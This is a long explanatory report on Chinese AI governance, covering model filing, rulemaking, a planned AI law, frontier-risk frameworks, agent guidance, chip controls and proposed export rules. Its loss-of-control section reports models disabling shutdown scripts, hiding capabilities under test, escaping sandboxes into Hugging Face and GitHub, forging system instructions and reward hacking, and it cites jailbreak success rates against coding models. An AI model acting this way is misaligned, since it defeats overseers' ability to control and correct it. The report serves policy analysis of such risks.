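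One argument for the filing rules is that they give companies certainty. A company with a filing number can list its product in app stores, show customers that officials have examined it, and update its model without another long review. Without a filing procedure, the company would still be liable for illegal content and would have to guess what regulators tolerate.

This argument is more convincing for companies that already have a filing number than for those still waiting. Applicants for model filing have no firm deadline and no appeal. The legal article *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* finds that authorities don't adequately perform their filing duties and that the rules are incomplete. Beijing's personal guidance helps, but an official's advice gives a company less certainty than a published rule.

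Nobody seems to have measured either effect properly. The most useful data would be the submission date and outcome of every application, including failed and withdrawn ones, and each company's size. If the rules hold companies back, small applicants should wait longer or drop out more often than large ones, and more small companies should enter the market in provinces that speed up their reviews.

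If the rules provide certainty, investment and sales should rise after a company gets its filing number, compared with similar companies with pending applications, and some companies should apply even when they don't have to. These voluntary applications would be evidence only in places without subsidies for filing, since elsewhere a company might apply just for the money. The CAC and its provincial offices presumably already have the application records.

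## Who writes China's AI rules and who can change them

The CAC writes most of China's AI rules, but other ministries, companies and scholars can get them changed before they take effect. Once a rule is in force, only the authorities can change it.

### From a party signal to local practice

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) divides Chinese AI rulemaking into four layers: events in the real world, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the party, debate among experts and companies, and bargaining inside the bureaucracy. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, so the process is less tidy than the list below. Most of the examples come from the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms.

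1. A problem catches officials' attention. In 2017 the party turned on ByteDance's news apps, because algorithms chose what each user read and the party feared losing control of the public agenda.
2. The party signals that it wants rules. A Central Committee document of December 2020 was the first party policy document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
3. Experts, companies and journalists suggest what the rules should contain. Reports on the dangerous working conditions of food couriers led to protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.
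4. The CAC writes a draft, often with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks.
5. It publishes the draft for comment, in this case in August 2021.
6. Other ministries sign the final text, which gives them a stake in enforcing it. Three joined the CAC in December 2021.
7. Technical committees turn general duties into tests and numbers, as TC260 did for generative AI.
8. Officials and companies work out the rest case by case. In early meetings about algorithm filing, CAC staff reportedly understood few of the technical details, and company representatives had to resort to metaphors.

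Chinese regulators sometimes act before a full rule is ready. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), they took stopgap measures against particular applications between 2017 and 2020 while policy analysts and technical organisations studied broader options. During the same period, Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes", and the term now appears in the title of the 2023 rule.

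Sheehan found no sign in 2023 that Xi had personally directed the AI rules the way he directed the zero-Covid policy. Many provisions came from think tanks or academics. Xi has since spoken about AI risks at a Politburo study session, so top leaders may be more involved now.

The public can comment on a draft rule, but not on everything that follows from it. For example, the testing procedure at local CAC offices was presumably never published in draft.

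### Ministries with different interests

| Body | Main job | Interest in AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content and data | Control over what models tell the public |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning | Growth, and limits on the cost of new rules |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry and telecoms | A competitive industry and industrial uses of AI |
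| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy | Research and its ethics |
| TC260 | Cybersecurity standards | Detailed tests, written with companies and under CAC influence |

The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy after the 2017 national plan, but it did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis, which the Cyberspace Administration of China dominated. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) gained influence in 2023, when it signed the generative AI measures second, ahead of five other agencies. The Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a rough measure of influence in Beijing. The NDRC also promoted reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence.

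The CAC still controls the filing system after these changes. It issues the filing numbers, and it can shape the requirements through TC260 without a new rule. A 2025 article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, described working through TC260 as the CAC's way of keeping its influence while it held back on binding rules. The CAC has since returned to binding rules with the 2026 decree on companion services.

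### The generative AI measures, from draft to final text

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. According to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, it approved a final version internally on 23 May. It published that version in July. The table shows four of the changes to the draft, based on Sun and Zeng's comparison and on Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

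| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (Article 7) | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output (now Article 14) | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop and remove the output, correct the model and report, with no three-month deadline |
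| Security assessment and filing (now Article 17) | All providers | Only services that meet the public-opinion test |
| Profiling users from what they type (Article 11) | Banned | Ban removed |

The change to the training data clause mattered most. No company can check billions of web pages for truth, so every provider would have breached the draft rules as soon as they took effect. Under the final text, a provider complies if it makes a serious effort.

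The narrower filing duty was worth less than it looks. Zhang thinks it spares many start-ups, but in practice every public-facing service has to file. (Zhang's paper also calls the assessment a licensing requirement, which puts Zhang closer to Sheehan than the lawyers' remarks quoted earlier suggest.)

Besides the fines, the final text dropped a duty to verify users' real identities, as the law firm Cooley (2023) notes. A few changes made the rules stricter. Sun and Zeng read Article 19 as letting inspectors demand the training data and algorithms themselves, where the draft required only descriptions. The duty to uphold "core socialist values" now applies to users as well as providers.

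Several groups pressed for a softer text. According to the Carnegie Endowment, scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. Baidu, which had released its Ernie chatbot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied quietly. Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes affiliated with authorities such as the MIIT. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) likewise gives industry consultation as the likely reason for the lighter burden.

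None of this proves that any company got a particular clause removed. The economy was also weak, with youth unemployment at 21.3% in June 2023, and leaders had their own reasons to reassure investors. Zhang sees the final text as a compromise after intense negotiation between the CAC and other authorities. The companies' complaints probably gave the pro-growth ministries useful arguments.

The known lobbying was about cost and technical feasibility. The political content rules remained intact after the consultation. The ban on profiling users was dropped, and users had no lobbyist comparable to Baidu.

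### Missing checks and partial substitutes

Chinese courts cannot strike down a departmental rule. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company can sue over an individual decision, such as a fine, but not over the rule itself. The State Council can annul a ministry's rule, but it belongs to the same party-led hierarchy as the ministries. China has no opposition party that could promise voters a repeal.

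China's press is not free, although Sheehan found the debate on AI unusually lively. The subject is technical and fairly new, and ministries have not spent decades defending their positions on it. Journalists could therefore expose the treatment of couriers. The limits are extremely narrow on a subject such as Taiwan, so a press campaign against political filtering in chatbots is almost unthinkable.

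Company lobbying partly substitutes for these checks. Angela Huyue Zhang described the main channels in a 2024 interview with The Wire China, a business magazine. Some executives sit in the national legislature or its advisory body, and Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, has submitted more than 50 proposals to the legislature. Companies also have state-owned investors with connections in the ministries, and they hire former regulators. Academics who advise both companies and regulators carry information between them. These channels work much better for Tencent than for a small developer.

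Scholars also write complete model laws. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced one in 2023. Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun led another, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which circulated among legal scholars in 2024. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse and allows training on copyrighted material in most cases. A Zhejiang University version followed in October 2026. These texts have no official status, and according to Geopolitechs, academic debate now has little effect on policy. Sheehan traced individual clauses in the early rules to scholars, but officials knew less about the technology then.

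Ordinary people can complain about an AI service under the generative AI measures, and they can comment on draft rules, though their opportunity to comment can be limited. On 26 November 2026, for example, the National Data Administration, an agency for data policy, published draft guidelines on data for AI. It gave the public until 6 December to respond by email with their name, employer or institution, and contact details, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). The 2023 draft of the generative AI measures was open for comment for a month. Ten days is enough time for a large company to respond, but having to identify themselves may deter individual critics.

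The draft favors industry. According to etnet, AI companies could argue for reduced or no liability if they had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions against harmful output.

### Zhang's theory of regulatory swings

Chinese regulators answer to their superiors rather than to voters. Zhang argues in the Wire China interview that this makes enforcement swing between too little and too much.

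While leaders want an industry to grow, regulators don't act on even serious complaints, because no agency wants to be seen obstructing the leaders. When leaders signal a crackdown, every agency hurries to prove its loyalty and protect its authority. Courts don't restrain the agencies and companies rarely resist, so the crackdown goes too far. It frightens investors, and the leaders then change course.

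Zhang's main case is the consumer internet. Regulators were lenient for years, until they halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020. Banking, competition, data and education regulators then acted against technology companies, whose market value fell by more than US$1 trillion. By 2023, the government was trying to win investors back.

Zhang predicted in 2024 that regulators would do too little about AI and that large companies such as Baidu and ByteDance would not face very aggressive action. This has mostly held up. The CAC cleared 11 companies within weeks of the 2023 measures taking effect, and when it penalized ByteDance over labels in 2026, it apparently did not impose a fine.

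The theory fits political content much less well. The CAC was testing chatbots before launch while enforcement was supposedly lax. Zhang allows for this, expecting leniency mainly on matters other than content, such as copyright and data protection. So the swing, if there is one, affects only part of AI regulation.

The harsh phase Zhang describes, in which many agencies turn on the same companies within months, has not come yet. The CAC's 2026 campaign was much larger than the one in 2025, but it was one regulator expanding an annual campaign. The closest thing so far is the treatment of DeepSeek, though that looks more like guarding a national asset than punishing a company. According to the Carnegie Endowment, provincial authorities reportedly screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff have handed over their passports.

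Zhang also says a crackdown may be slow to come because regulators remember the last one. When the video game regulator published draft rules in December 2023, the market reaction was far worse than the regulator had expected. Still, three years of lenient treatment doesn't tell us much about whether a crackdown will come, since consumer internet companies had at least five such years before 2020.

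The Carnegie Endowment's rival explanation, based on leaders' confidence in China's technology and on economic growth, gives no clear forecast either. Since 2025 Chinese AI has looked strong while the economy has looked weak, and these conditions support opposite forecasts.

### The comprehensive AI law

China still has no comprehensive AI law, and no official draft is public. In 2023 Sheehan expected a draft that year or the next, because internet regulation had developed in a similar way, with many narrow rules preceding the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. Official promises of an AI law then became vaguer, but have recently become firmer again.

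| Date | Source of the promise | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | State Council work plan | Preparation of a draft AI law for the legislature |
| 2024 | State Council work plan | The same |
| 2025 | State Council work plan | Legislation for the "sound development" of AI, with no draft law listed |
| March 2026 | Report of the legislature's Standing Committee | Further research on AI legislation |
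| May 2026 | State Council work plan | Faster work on "comprehensive legislation", with no draft law listed |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC official | Faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation |

The 2023 entry comes from Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), and the next two come from a commentary by Zhang Linghan that Geopolitechs (2025) quotes. The March 2026 wording comes from Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026).

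The preface to the State Council's 2026 legislative plan promises faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, but the plan doesn't list an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). It lists 14 draft laws for submission to the legislature, each with a named drafting body, and another 28 in preparation. The plan does include a revision of the 2000 measures on internet information services, which required some websites to get a license and others to file.

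English reports can make China's commitment to AI legislation sound firmer than it is. Global Times (2026), citing Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng, wrote in May that China "will accelerate legislation" on AI. The Chinese wording in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法* (2026) is closer to "speed up study and advancement" of such legislation.

The NDRC went further on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised a basic AI law and legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also announced safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. A Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, also mentions transition periods for companies, trial schemes in individual sectors and regular reviews of existing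 rules.

All of that has only been announced. So far China has Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, the departmental rules, the technical standards and the Supreme People's Court's opinion. Neither report of Wang's statement includes a date for a draft or identifies who will write it.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, argues in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (People's Daily, 2026) that perfect rules are unrealistic so early in a technology's life and could stifle it. Narrow rules are also quicker to replace. But waiting leaves the most important duties in documents that ministries can rewrite themselves, and companies have to piece together their rights from several agencies' texts. A law could add the deadline and appeal that the filing system lacks, though the November statement, as reported, contains no promise of either.

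The next formal opportunity comes in 2027, when, according to Xinhua's *开创法治中国建设新局面* (2026), officials will start drafting the legislative plan for the next Standing Committee. A place on that plan, with a named drafting body, would be a firmer commitment than anything officials have announced since 2024.

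## How China handles dangerous capabilities and loss of control

China's binding AI rules grew mainly out of concern about political content and, to a lesser extent, privacy, discrimination and working conditions. Since 2024, officials and state-backed experts have also raised concerns about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Most of what Chinese bodies have published on these two dangers is still advice.

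### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was the first Chinese framework to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260, the committee behind the filing tests, wrote it under the CAC's guidance and expanded it a year later. The table draws on the same news report and on Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

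| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | Shorter discussion | Terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI. Developers should keep such material out of training data |
| Open-weight models | No comparable discussion | Flaws in a base model spread to models built on it, and criminals can train "malicious models" more easily |
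| Loss of control | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. Humans should keep the final decision, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for emergencies |

Neither version is binding, and some of the remedies are weak. For open-weight models, TC260 proposed little more than better assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer liken version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, but they expected China to turn its advice into binding standards and rules much faster. A year later, the closest to a binding result was a mandatory standard on AI agents that was still being drafted.

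The subject has reached higher levels of China's government. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council's information office said the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses were increasingly prominent. In its newsletter AI Safety in China, Concordia AI said it believed no earlier policy document directly from the central government had singled out that risk. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told China's main AI conference that AI should "always remain under human control".

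On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that the concern was that such models could escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attack real systems.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published two weeks later, is also not binding. The main change is that it now cites things models have reportedly done. Some refused to shut down and edited or disabled the shutdown script, some noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do, and some broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

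TC260 also says that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards, while users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't fix every copy.

### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment app. On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued guidance on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The three agencies want better ways to deal with an agent that breaks the rules:

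- Detect: tools that notice abnormal behaviour, or inputs that someone has designed to trick the agent.
- Intervene and block: rules and guardrails inside the agent, and joint review by people and machines that can intercept an action.
- Recover: the ability to put things right afterwards. For important uses, the agencies also suggest a traceable record of what the agent did, possibly on a blockchain.

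Recovery gets the least detail, although it is probably the hardest. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that someone has already read.

The guidance also calls for sorting decisions into three groups: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them, and the agent may not go beyond what users have authorised. The agencies did not assign any specific decisions to these groups, so it is still unclear whether an agent may pay a bill or email a customer without asking.

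Reuters described the duties to detect and block as requirements on developers, which is stronger than the Chinese wording. In the bilingual text on Sinocism, a newsletter about China, the clause appears in a passage on software tools and does not specify who must comply. The safety items also set no fines or deadlines.

Some AI agents may face stricter duties. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant ministries are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, the agencies prefer self-assessment and supervision by platforms. Filing would then depend on what a system can do and where it is used, not only on its influence on public opinion.

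The state also wants agents to spread quickly. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named "behavioral loss-of-control" as a risk and restated the national 2027 target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think Americans who fear runaway agents assume the agents will have unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. That argument looks weaker after Framework 3.0, because such limits help only if the agent can't change them, and TC260's own examples include models that disabled the shutdown script and models that got past their access limits.

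### Three standards in preparation

| Standard | Would it bind? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI agents | Yes, as a mandatory national standard | Drafting had begun by September 2026 |
| Grading AI applications by risk | Probably not, since standards of this type are usually recommended | TC260 published a draft on 15 July 2026 |
| Safety over the whole life cycle of AI | Unclear | An NDRC official announced it on 3 November 2026, with no reported date |

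The agent standard matters most because companies would have to follow it. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The tests will determine how much it covers. A standard limited to leaked passwords and excessive permissions would be useful but would do little about an agent that deceives its testers.

China Briefing, a business advisory publication, describes the grading draft as a two-step process. A developer or operator first identifies an application's risks from its setting, task and capabilities, including how independently it acts. The risks cover computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking, and ethics. The developer or operator then judges how likely and how severe each harm would be, and picks one of five levels from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The strictest applicable level counts for the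 whole application.

China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, but the year is probably a mistake. 13 September 2026 would be exactly 60 days after publication, and if that was the deadline, the consultation is over.

Grading risks by likelihood and severity is known to work poorly for rare disasters. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, used a similar method in a November 2025 report. It rated loss of control as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and so gave it medium-low priority. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to revisit that estimate. The draft grades applications, so a powerful model that a company is still testing internally may not get a grade.

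### Who tests frontier models

CAICT has also published some of the most concrete Chinese test results. AI Safety in China summarises CAICT's tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

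Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions built PACEbench, a more realistic hacking test with several computers and real defences such as web application firewalls. In late 2025, none of the seven models they tested got past these defences, and the researchers concluded that models were not yet a significant threat. These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

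The China AI Safety and Development Association is the nearest Chinese counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. Being a counterpart to these institutes doesn't make it a regulator, and the detailed test results reported here all come from other bodies.

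Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, AI Safety in China reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tests.

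Foreign testers also check Chinese models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that users could get around DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking just by asking again, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

### What developers do on their own

In the clearest measured example, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

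The removal had a small effect. It lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but the new model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. TC260's advice to leave out material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons might work better, because that knowledge is more specialised. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so anyone with the data and computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

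Other companies have taken steps that are harder to assess. Seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI safety commitments by early 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and ByteDance set up a new safety department.

In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, ASPI analyst Alex Colville reviewed the developers' technical papers and found that all the developers struggle with reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported agents that used network access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems.

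None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox. Reuters reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a UK AI Security Institute sandbox in August. Colville describes an August test of the same model by the American start-up Frontier Security, in which a misconfigured sandbox let the model reach GitHub. These are probably the same event. If so, it shows that the model will leave a sandbox when it can, but not that it can defeat good security.

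If a technical paper doesn't mention an incident, that is weak evidence that none happened, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and announced that future findings would go through state databases.

### Would filing stop a dangerous model?

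On an optimistic reading, model filing already gives China a way to block models before release, which other governments would have to create. In 2023, companies delayed launches for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules. TC260 could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the existing standard without a new law.

The political will may exist too. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay makes the subject safer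 for officials to act on, though it isn't a rule.

On a sceptical reading, regulators still look mainly at content and lack the skill to test for much else. The filing standard supports the point about content, since it requires hundreds of questions on politics and none on building weapons. CAICT itself observed that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks. AI Safety in China pointed out that TC260's September 2025 guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents don't explicitly address frontier risks either.

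The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) can run hacking tests, but it has no known part in the filing system, and there is no public sign that a bad result affects a filing. Testing an agent also takes far more work than asking a model a list of questions, because testers have to build a realistic environment and watch what the agent does in it.

Even with skilled testers, filing would miss some of these risks because the check comes before public launch. It doesn't cover internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check at launch would have come too late. New versions of a filed model also rarely seem to go through filing again. Filing may not apply when a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, since that isn't obviously a service to the Chinese public.

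Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a more direct tool, a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions. The party could probably stop a Chinese company informally today, but a law would specify who decides and on what grounds.

The sceptical reading fits China's practice in 2026 better, but the CAC could fairly quickly build what the optimistic reading describes if its leaders wanted to.

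A new filing standard with pass marks for hacking, weapons knowledge or deception would be strong evidence of a change. So would a rule that covers models before launch, or a case in which officials held back a model because of its capabilities rather than its political output. Speeches and further versions of the framework would be much weaker evidence.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that only a major security incident could turn Beijing against open-weight releases. Based on China's handling of Covid-19, Schaefer expects that it would then withhold information about what had happened.

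## China's controls on computing power and on exporting models

Filing requirements apply once a company offers a model to the Chinese public. Before a model is trained, Beijing can also influence which chips the developer buys and where data centres go. After training, it can restrict the model's transfer to other countries, and a draft of October 2026 would require export licences for several of China's largest models.

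### How Beijing steers purchases of foreign chips

Chinese chips have yet to match those of Nvidia, an American company, for training AI. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022. Since 2025, China has also discouraged its own companies from buying some of the chips that the United States still allows.

In an early public step, the CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, one of Nvidia's less advanced chips. The CAC's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It also cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed experts who said that Nvidia's remote shutdown technology was already mature. The CAC asked for an explanation and supporting documents, according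 to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), but did not announce a ban.

The instructions that followed are known only from press reports. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that authorities had sent companies notices against using the H20, worded most strongly for government and national security work.

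The dispute then moved to the H200, a more powerful chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the US Commerce Department set the conditions in January. The conditions included limiting sales to China to half the quantity sold to American customers and requiring the chips to pass tests in the United States.

That same month, Chinese customs told its agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip "unless necessary". One source called this "basically a ban for now".

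*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported in July that Beijing would relax its position and allow limited purchases to ease a shortage of computing power for training, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

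| Date | What Chinese officials did | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Summoned Nvidia over the H20 | CAC statement that cites three laws |
| August 2025 | Sent companies notices against using the H20 | Unnamed sources |
| Autumn 2025 | Told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips | Unnamed sources |
| January 2026 | Told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted | Unnamed sources |
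| July and August 2026 | Allowed limited H200 purchases and the first deliveries | Press reports |

Only the summons came with a published text, so companies can't check what counts as a "necessary" purchase and have no formal decision to challenge. This suits officials, who can tighten or relax the controls within days without amending a rule.

### Where chip purchases stand in December 2026

About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November without approval to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries, but Beijing had not approved large imports. The Information, an American technology publication, reported in July that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, a third of the Hong Kong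 stockpile, and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

The shortage has raised prices. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about US$900,000) for a server with eight H200 chips, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed this on 17 November but gave no public reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Sales of these chips to Chinese customers were US$2.4 billion in the previous quarter.

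Chinese developers had also been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced that it would require a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that serves Chinese companies on a large scale. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that all three companies are moving part of their 2027 spending to Chinese suppliers as a result. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of that budget.

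The companies' immediate reason for this shift is the American rule, and Beijing's instructions are not the main cause. Chinese chipmakers also can't produce enough to meet demand. The harm to developers already looks substantial. Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months.

Beijing's next decision is whether to let companies buy the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow in China, in bulk. Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million of them, but Nvidia plans to make only 6 million over the next one to two years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. In early tests, large groups of these chips could handle the first stage of training for small models.

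### Data centres, the national computing network and subsidies

A large data centre in China needs ordinary planning permissions, such as those for land and grid connection. Big projects also go through an energy review before construction, in which officials check how much electricity the building will use and how efficiently. They don't assess the models that customers will train there.

The government also steers where data centres go. In 2022, it approved eight national computing hubs under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (东数西算). Most demand comes from the coast, but western provinces have cheaper land and plenty of wind and solar power. Work that tolerates some delay, such as storage and much of AI training, can move west, while services that need instant responses stay near their users. The national computing network is the wider plan to link these sites so that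 a company in Shanghai could rent capacity in Gansu. It coordinates many public and private owners.

Several cities also issue computing vouchers (算力券), which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power. The vouchers lower the cost of training for start-ups and give the government a way to attach conditions to its funding.

The clearest example is guidance requiring new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and said they would decide on more advanced projects case by case. One project in the north-west stopped before construction began.

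Reuters' review of tenders found more than US$100 billion in state funding for AI data centres since 2021, and most data centres in China have received some. The guidance could therefore cover most of the sector, including private companies. But Reuters' sources did not name the regulator that issued it, and it was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces.

None of China's main published AI rules requires an operator to report a large training run. Model filing doesn't cover internal use, and the new export rules apply only to transfers abroad. Officials may still learn about such a run through state investors, energy use or informal contact. There could also be an unpublished instruction to report large runs, since the chip guidance was not publicly known until Reuters reported it.

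### What Announcement 48 proposes

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold its American business. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 more entries, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48. Twenty-three of the new entries concern AI, and the rest cover biomedicine and solar power.

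Six of the AI entries would ban exports and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The examples below come from the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that generates and alters malicious code to attack critical systems, models trained on China's "core data", high-performance agents for defence or core government systems |
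| Licence | Core technology of the most advanced models, models trained on "important data", AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

"Important data" roughly means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. That particular entry would not cover a model trained on such data if the data was lawfully public. It also would not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer met several safety conditions, including that the model must not reproduce the data.

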